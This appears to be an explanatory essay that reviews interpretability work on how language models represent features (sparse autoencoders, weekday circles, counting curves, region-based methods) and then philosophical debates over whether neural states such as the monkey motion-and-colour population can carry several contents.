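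This is a severe test because it provides only half of the roughly 200 dimensions that would be enough, by the estimate from compressed sensing, to recover the values of 20 active features out of 3,200. Still, it shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well from mostly wrong directions.

Text itself can also produce entries that are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, especially in larger models, the entries scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an entry can pick out a word without the network having learned anything. However, entries in later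 layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models than in the random ones, where entries still responded to only one or a few.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. High average scores can no longer count as evidence that a list contains the model's own features. The Arabic entry has better support, because Bricken and colleagues checked its activity and its effects on the output in detail. They also ran a control with shuffled weights, in which most of the entries they could interpret responded to single tokens. This evidence supports the claim that the model detects Arabic script, but it doesn't prove that it does so along exactly that direction.

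### One feature in several dimensions

Several extracted directions can also represent one feature together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation or shift of its coordinates can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they may be independent, and dog breeds could fail it because a dog usually has only one breed.

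A circle can't be split into two independent features, because each coordinate limits the other without determining it. Suppose the days of the week form a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A sparse autoencoder can rebuild Tuesday from dictionary entries along the two axes, with activations that total 1.40, or from a single entry pointing at Tuesday, with an activation of 1. Training penalizes total activation, so the autoencoder tends to learn many entries around the circle. Each looks like a separate feature, and the list of entries doesn't show that they belong to the same circle.

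Engels and colleagues recovered such shapes by grouping entries with similar write directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They found few other interpretable shapes and couldn't tell whether models have few or the method misses them. Correlations in the training text can produce circles, so finding one doesn't show that the model uses it.

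### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position in the plane where the days form a circle, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. The plane therefore carries nearly all the information about the day that later layers use.

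GPT-2 has the same circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, about as many as guessing would give. So a model can have these circles and still be unable to do the task they seem suited to.

A model that reads the month from a circle may not calculate by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B what month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converted 14 to February. The features it used for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. This is compatible with the earlier experiment if the model reads the starting month from the circle and uses another mechanism to do the addition.

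Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle of days represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) later fits smooth curves through activations and reports that distances along a curve match differences in the model's output.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the behaviour changes smoothly only when one steers close to the output. Steering Llama-3.1-8B around the circle of days at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

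They also tested whether the model uses this movement to represent time. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing it the same distance outside the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a text was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved from one of them towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gap between them.

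On this evidence, the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle, which makes an autoencoder's separate entry for each day look more reasonable. But the days of the week are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous quantities for later work.

### A curve for counting

A character count is closer to a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already in the current line.

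The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that a single direction captures the whole representation. A curve can twist and also rise steadily along one axis, as a spiral staircase does, and a linear probe can read the count from that axis.

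The curve lets the model detect ranges, because each stretch of it can extend furthest in its own direction and be picked out by reading along that direction with a threshold. If the curve were a straight line, one read direction with a threshold could detect "more than 35 characters" but not "between 35 and 55". The researchers' autoencoder-like method found ten entries that each picked out a stretch of the curve, usually with two or three active at once.

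*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can learn a small group of directions that together span the whole curve, or it can learn a separate direction for each part of the curve, as happened with the counts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace did much more harm than removing a random subspace of the same size, but only where a line break came next. They then took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this in only the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

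Unlike the month calculation, this one uses the geometry. Some of the model's attention heads rotate one counting curve to match another, so that the two overlap strongly when the line is nearly full. Describing the same mechanism with the ten entries is possible but takes many more parts.

### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, look for directions that apply within one region of activation space, rather than directions that mean the same thing everywhere. Their method divides the space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of its own. It describes an activation by its region and its position relative to the centre. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers film genres, and its directions separate fantasy, television comedy and detective stories.

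On average, 96% of a region-based description was interpretable, weighted by the size of its parts, compared with 29% for autoencoders. The comparison is uneven because people evaluated the regions by judging whether an activation's neighbours shared a concept, while a language model evaluated the autoencoders by checking published descriptions of their entries against the text.

In intervention experiments, the researchers tried to change one property of a place in Gemma-2-2B, such as its continent, without changing the others. Interventions using the regions scored 85.7 for continents, compared with 71.7 for an autoencoder, and using only the regions' centres worked equally well. In multiple-choice questions, where the model has to keep track of an answer's position, using only the centres lowered the score from 80 to 39. Some information therefore depends on which region an activation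 is in, and some on where it lies within the region.

Splitting still occurs with regions. A broad theme such as emotions covers several neighbouring regions, and regions tend to become narrower when the researcher allows more of them.

### Separating the method from the model

Researchers can learn what the method contributes by holding the model fixed. If retraining the autoencoder from a new random start or with a longer list of entries changes the entries, the change must come from the autoencoder, although the distinctions it finds can still be real. The weekday circles and the counting curve are more likely to be facts about the model, because they appear in averages of activations without any autoencoder. The curve that researchers draw between the weekdays, however, is a product of the method. Sense-blindness is at least partly in the model, since Ait Hou and Hwa found that the neurons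 of nine models responded more similarly to one word in two senses than to two words with the same meaning.

To test whether absorption comes from the autoencoder or the model, one could set the activation at "lion" along the probe's first-letter direction to its value for a word that starts with T, then ask the model for the first letter. If the answer changes as it does for other words that start with L, the model has a general first-letter feature that the autoencoder failed to capture for "lion". If the answer changes only when one also replaces the part of the activation specific to "lion", the model itself stores the first letter of "lion" separately.

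Researchers could test splits with a similar swap, replacing the contribution of one base64 entry with the same amount of another and checking whether the model's predictions change. For unstable entries, they could replace everything in the entries' shared plane with its values from another input. If the plane is the model's real unit, the effect should be the same whichever autoencoder they used to find it, even when the individual entries differ.

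These interventions should use values from real inputs, because Hewitt's optimised vectors steer models along directions that the models may never use themselves. Researchers should also repeat each intervention with directions kept close to their random starting values. If these work equally well, the experiment has not shown that the model itself uses the learned directions.

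## Must a mental or neural representation have only one content?

Philosophers call a physical state that represents something a vehicle, and what it represents its content. In a car's fuel gauge, the vehicle is the position of the needle and the content is the amount of fuel in the tank. An experimenter who swaps the value along one activation direction and watches the output is treating that direction as a vehicle.

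A fuel gauge represents the fuel level because people built it to do so. Many philosophers think that brain states have content without anyone giving it to them, and call this original content. Naturalistic theories try to explain original content through facts such as what a state responds to, what it causes, and what evolution or learning shaped it to do. Pragmatic theories hold that what a neural state represents also depends on what researchers want to explain. A recent argument uses states with several contents to decide between the two views.

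An older puzzle is which content a state has. When a frog snaps at a fly, the active cells might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving object. These are usually competing descriptions of one content. But the direction and colour of a moving stimulus are separate facts, and one state could represent both.

### Several contents on the same resources

In his dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder defined a representation as distributed when a single point in the space of possible states represents many contents at once.

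Van Gelder required that different items in a distributed representation use the same resources, either as patterns of activity over the same units or as associations in the same weights. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains why he found the looser definitions already in use too weak. One requires only that many units take part in representing each item, but a mental image may also spread over a patch of cortex, and nobody calls it distributed for that reason. Another requires units that respond to broad, overlapping ranges, so that several imprecise responses together locate something precisely, but overlapping circles on a map can do this too.

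This sharing comes in degrees, because some items may use only part of the resources. The number of items that can share them is also limited. LibreTexts gives the example of a Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the connections between its units and can hold only about 0.18 patterns per unit, or about 180 in a network of 1,000 units.

Van Gelder called this sharing superposition, using the word more broadly than interpretability researchers do. Features with orthogonal directions can share neurons without interfering, and van Gelder would still call them superposed. Anthropic also distinguishes two kinds of distributed representation, composition and superposition. A population of neurons can thus have many contents without having more features than dimensions.

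Sharing resources doesn't separate neural networks from older models of the mind either. A feature list, for example, can use "furry" to describe both dogs and cats. In a later entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder allowed that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources "may be misguided", and that the essence of distribution might be some other property.

### Do beliefs stored together lose their separate effects?

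If beliefs share their storage, it is unclear how one of them could cause an action while the others do nothing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in one kind of network, no single belief could cause an action on its own. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have their own effects and that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

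Their other example is Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the village hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train. Either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

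If human memory works like a network in which every weight helps store every proposition, no separate part of the network stores the belief about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues therefore saw no way for that belief to be active while the belief about the train stayed idle. They concluded that if such models are right, beliefs as everyday psychology describes them do not exist. They took no position on whether the models are right.

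Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, divides the argument into four steps:

1. The network has no separate part that represents a particular proposition.
2. Therefore the representation of that proposition has no causal role of its own.
3. Everyday psychology says that particular beliefs do have causal roles.
4. So if the best models of the mind are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

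Egan rejects the move from the first step to the second, because a state spread over many units can still have effects. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which can cause the disease even if biochemistry has no single category for the molecules that make it up. Biochemists can in fact describe that mutation exactly, as one changed letter of DNA, but her general point does not depend on the example.

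A network can store two answers in the same weights and still lose one without losing the other. Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 1, and answers one question with their sum, 4, and another with their difference, 2. Changing both weights to 2 leaves the first answer at 4 but turns the second into 0. Egan cites a small distributed network, built by Forster and Saidel, in which one can also add or delete a single representation.

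The separation fails when the network stores more answers than it has weights. If it answers a third question with the first weight alone, the same edit changes that answer from 3 to 2, so forgetting one answer alters another. Some linked losses are compatible with everyday psychology. Egan points out that if Henry forgets he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Losses that spread to unrelated beliefs are harder to reconcile with everyday psychology, so how far the argument of Ramsey and colleagues succeeds depends on how much the stored items interfere with each other.

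If we could change what the network stores about the hotel without changing what it stores about the train, we could also settle Clouseau's case by checking whether the network still reached the conclusion. Researchers have made comparable edits in language models, for instance by changing the activation vector for Miles Davis so that the model names the guitar as his instrument. These edits change activations, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with long-term memories, which a network stores in its weights. The edits show that information spread across many units can have separate effects, but not that every stored belief does.

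### Neurons that seem to stand for one thing

Some psychologists hold a localist view, on which the brain has a dedicated unit for each familiar word, object or person. Mike Page, who defended this view in a 2000 manifesto, allowed that a localist model can also contain distributed representations, as long as it has dedicated units somewhere. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers argued that recordings of very selective neurons support the localist view. The best-known example is a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

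David Plaut and James McClelland replied to Bowers that distributed networks can also contain highly selective units. They also objected that localists had not specified which set of things a dedicated unit represents. A neuron that responds only to one actress's picture in an experiment might represent her, a type of face, or something else that the other pictures happened to lack.

Testing a monkey's face cells with only a few pictures can mislead researchers about what the cells encode. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a study in which Chang and Tsao represented each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. A cell's response was the dot product of these numbers with the cell's own axis, and on average a cell encoded about six of the 50 dimensions. In a simplified example with two dimensions and the axis (0.6,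 0.8), the faces (5, 0) and (1, 3) both give a response of 3. An experimenter who showed only the first face might conclude that the cell stands for that person. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 such cells together, although no single cell identified anyone.

Bowers also argued from a problem that networks need to avoid, the superposition catastrophe, in which different combinations of patterns give the same sum. This can happen when patterns that share units are added together, but not when they occur one at a time. In 2014 Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a task with a 30-word vocabulary. According to *Superposition Catastrophe*, a set of notes on the study, the network's hidden units became selective when sums of items could be ambiguous, but not when the letter coding prevented ambiguity.

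This is evidence that the need to hold several things at once can produce selective units, since changing that need changed the units. It doesn't show that selective cells in the brain arose for this reason, and networks can hold several things at once in other ways. Onion codes in small recurrent networks, for example, store several symbols at different scales.

The effects of damage are another source of evidence. When one patient loses only one of two abilities and another loses only the other, neuropsychologists often infer that each ability has its own place in the brain. LibreTexts describes distributed networks built by Martha Farah that showed similarly specific losses after local damage, which seemed to undermine the inference. But Medler, Dawson and Kingstone then trained a network on a logic problem and removed its 16 hidden units one at a time. Removing units with more local functions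 caused more severe and specific losses. Training can therefore produce local functions that nobody designed into the network. But a unit with a local function can still serve several related contents, so these results don't show how many contents a unit has.

### Motion and colour in one population

Many neurons respond to several experimental variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience* (Burnston, 2020) reports that it is widespread in perceptual and frontal cortex and also occurs below the cortex, citing Rigotti and colleagues (2013) and others. The case philosophers discuss most is an experiment published by Mante and colleagues in 2013.

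Two macaques watched a cloud of red and green dots. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved randomly, and the proportions of the two colours varied between trials. A cue indicated whether the monkey should report the main direction or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Most of them responded to at least two of four variables: motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice.

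Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, use two invented neurons to explain how such a mixture can still keep the variables apart. If motion has the value X and colour the value Y, the neurons' firing rates are

n₁ = X/2 + Y/2 and n₂ = X/2 − Y/2.

Both rates are needed to work out either the motion or the colour. Their sum is X and their difference is Y, so motion has its own axis, (1, 1), and colour has another, (1, −1), like the rotated directions for "French" and "formal".

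The monkeys' neurons behaved similarly. Stronger motion moved the population's activity further along one axis, and a stronger colour majority moved it further along another. Both effects occurred whichever feature the monkeys had to report. The feature they were supposed to ignore also slightly biased their choices.

The right angle between the axes is partly a product of the analysis. Burnston explains that Mante and colleagues reduced the recordings to 12 main dimensions, looked for the direction that best followed each variable, and then made these directions orthogonal. This matters little for separating the variables, because suitable read directions can separate features whose write directions overlap but are linearly independent. The plotted activity is also an average over correct trials, not the state of the brain at one moment. Aoi and colleagues later reanalyzed the same data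 and found that information about both features remained available in further dimensions after it faded from the original axes. Each feature may therefore occupy several dimensions at different times rather than a single line.

Recordings alone don't show that the brain reads these axes. To find out how it could, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on the task and gave it brief pulses of motion or colour. In motion trials, a motion pulse lastingly moved the network's state towards one choice, while the effect of a colour pulse faded. In colour trials, the reverse happened. The cue therefore determined which feature could influence the choice, even though all the artificial neurons received both. This is causal evidence about the model, and it makes the same mechanism plausible in the monkeys.

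### An argument that researchers help to fix content

Hacohen and Vishne think this experiment creates a problem for every naturalistic theory of neural content. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neuroscientists treat one population state as representing several distinct contents, such as motion and colour.
2. Representation is an exclusive relation, so for a state to represent X is for it to represent only X.
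3. A state can therefore have two contents only relative to different factors. Relative to factor A it represents motion and nothing else, and relative to factor B it represents colour and nothing else.
4. Nature may supply both factors, for example as two evolved functions, but it supplies them together and gives no reason to consider either one alone.
5. Researchers can consider one factor alone. Their interests therefore help to determine what the state represents.

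They compare representation to marriage under a rule that allows only one spouse. Someone could be legally married to one person in country A and to another in country B. If the two countries united and kept the rule, neither marriage could remain valid. Their other example is the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. It represents both animals, but only relative to different viewers, or to one viewer at different times.

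Hacohen and Vishne conclude that neural representations have no original content. They extend this even to states with only one known content, because they think neuroscience should have a single notion of representation. They leave open whether thoughts have original content. On their view, researchers only choose between the factors, which can themselves be natural.

### Does representing one thing exclude representing another?

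The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Hacohen and Vishne defend in several ways. They begin with the philosopher Franz Brentano's description of mental states as directed towards an object, and say that being directed towards X is not being directed towards Y. These are indeed different relations, but that leaves open whether one thing can stand in both, as a signpost with two arms does when it points to two towns.

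They also appeal to error. If a neuron represents red, then firing strongly when nothing red is present is a mistake, whatever else is there. This gives a standard for judging the neuron's response to any stimulus, but only for whether the response is right about red. Suppose the population's activity indicates dots that move right and are mostly red, when the dots move right but are mostly green. The activity is then correct about motion and wrong about colour. Hacohen and Vishne accept this possibility. They value orthogonal axes because a population can misrepresent one feature while still representing others correctly.

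Hacohen and Vishne's remaining defence relies on contents that combine features with "or" or "and". A green stimulus that moves left fits the content "red or moving left" but not the content "red", so the two contents are different. Hacohen and Vishne infer that a state with the first content cannot also have the second. This inference works only if a state can't be correct with respect to one content and incorrect with respect to another, which is the point in dispute.

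These considerations support the weaker principle that each content has its own conditions for being correct. A single state could have several contents and meet the conditions for only some of them. Suppose a state represents dots as moving right and mostly red, but the dots are mostly green. Treating motion and colour as separate contents explains why a monkey in a motion trial still looks at the correct target, because only the motion content has to be right. A single combined content, "moving right and mostly red", would be false and wouldn't explain the monkey's correct choice.

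The fourth premise is also open to doubt, as the marriage example shows. Each country's law applies whether or not anyone is thinking about that country, so both marriages are legal facts at once and nobody has to choose between them. Uniting the countries causes a problem because a single law replaces the two. Two functions of a brain state don't merge just because they belong to one brain.

Hacohen and Vishne anticipate part of this reply, arguing that even if each function comes from its own process of natural selection, there are still two processes, and attending to one is already a choice. But a naturalist can accept that nature provides both functions together, as long as the state has one content relative to the first and another relative to the second. Researchers choose which of these facts to mention, as they would when describing an organ with two functions. The duck–rabbit drawing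 is a special case because someone made it for viewers to interpret.

### One signal for two purposes

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops a naturalistic account of representation that allows one state to have several contents. The account starts with outcomes that a system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. What a state represents depends on which of its correlations with the world directly explain how the system achieves those outcomes. The same state can have two contents if different parts of the system rely on different correlations.

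Shea's clearest example is the copy of a motor command that the nervous system sends to perception. The signal means roughly "move like this" for the muscles and "I am moving like this" for perception, which helps the animal distinguish its own movement from movement in the world. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, uses such a signal. Pressure at its front normally triggers a reflex that steadies it, but the command to move forward cancels the reflex so that the worm can advance.

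Animals also send signals with two audiences. When a chicken sees a predator, it calls to warn other chickens and to tell the predator that it has been spotted. If a chicken called only because it had heard another one call, the warning could be true while the message to the predator was false, because that chicken had not seen the predator. The two audiences can respond differently whether or not any researcher takes an interest.

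However, Shea does not give a representation a separate content for each use. People can compare the number of tones they hear with the number of dots they see, apparently because one part of the brain records both numbers. Shea argues that its activity represents number in both cases, rather than tones in one and dots in the other, while another state records what kind of items they are. This explains how people can make the comparison.

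In the monkey experiment, Shea describes one vehicle that varies along two dimensions, one for colour and one for motion, and a second vehicle for the cue. The first vehicle's correlations with the dots' colour and motion explain how the monkey gets its juice reward. Shea rejects the view that this vehicle represents only motion when the task is to report motion, because that view overlooks how the same variation in colour drives the choice when the cue changes. Shea accepts some uncertainty about exactly what the colour dimension represents, which could be "most of the dots are red" or "the middle of the screen is mostly red", for example.

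If this account works, the experiment doesn't require researchers to select a content. But Shea decides between candidate contents by asking which gives the better explanation. Burnston objects that a division that helps people understand a process may not exist in the brain. If what counts as a better explanation depends on the researcher, then so does content, as the pragmatic view holds, even without assuming exclusivity. Egan later goes further and treats content as a gloss that helps people follow a theory but doesn't explain anything itself.

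Heemskerk replies to Egan with a test that depends on the brain rather than the researcher: content should include only what later brain areas can decode from the activity. Scientists can often decode more, because they know what they showed the animal and can use more powerful methods. In the study of face cells, the cells for shape and those for appearance carry out the same mathematical operation, a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that they differ only in their contents. However, the study mainly showed what the researchers could decode. It is still a hypothesis that the brain decodes the same information in the same way.

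### What counts as the vehicle?

Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole population as the vehicle, and list its axes among the factors that researchers can focus on. One could instead treat each axis as a vehicle. In their two-neuron example, the sum n₁ + n₂ would be the vehicle for motion and the difference n₁ − n₂ the vehicle for colour. The sum and difference are as physical as the firing rates, and another neuron could respond to either by weighting its two inputs. Each vehicle would have a single content, so the data would be compatible with exclusivity and give no reason to bring in researchers' interests.

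Burnston reaches a similar position by criticising Shea. Because nearly every neuron takes part in everything, Burnston sees no principled way to decide whether the population contains one vehicle with two dimensions, two vehicles, or one vehicle with a third dimension for the cue. Burnston therefore proposes that a system has distinct vehicles if different task variables have distinct effects on how its activity develops, and if these effects help it do the task. Vehicles defined this way can overlap completely in space.

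Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* applies the same idea to language models and counts directions in activation space as vehicles. Mallory thinks there are other kinds of vehicle too, because attention can use the distances between activations. A model may therefore contain several kinds at once.

Choosing the axis does not always leave one content per vehicle. The answer also depends on whether "vehicle" means the axis or a particular value on it:

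| Case | Contents of the whole population | Contents of one axis | Contents of one value on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and colour in the monkeys | Several | One | One |
| Two on/off features on one line, one counting double | Two | Two | One combination, such as "both present" |
| A single motor signal that perception also uses | Two | Two | Two, a command and a report |

For the monkeys, the dispute does depend on what counts as the vehicle. When two features share one line, someone who holds that a representation has only one content could treat each value on the line, rather than the whole line, as the vehicle. That reply doesn't work for the motor signal, because the same value has different contents for the different systems that use it. This example depends on anatomy, though, because, as Shea notes, the nervous system may sometimes send two separate signals, and then each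 would have its own content.

Proponents of the axis view also have to explain why some axes count and others don't. The firing rate of n₁ alone is half the sum of motion and colour, so its axis tracks something too, as does every other direction in the plane. Burnston and Heemskerk would count only the directions that affect what the system does next, but this still requires deciding how large an effect is enough. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that neuroscientists set such boundaries by convention, or by what their instruments can resolve. They recognise the "same" pattern in two brains only after averaging or smoothing away much of the detail. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but poor support for the claim that vehicles exist independently of that practice.

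Mace and Adina Roskies add that researchers identify a vehicle by first assuming its content. *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* accepts that researchers have to start from an experimental variable, such as a feature of the stimulus. Mante and colleagues found their motion axis this way, by looking for the direction that best followed motion, so it is unsurprising that motion seems to be its only content. A test for other content would vary factors not used to choose the axis, such as reward size, and check whether activity along it changes. It would also need to establish which later neurons read the axis and what they use it for, because two groups could read the same value for different purposes.
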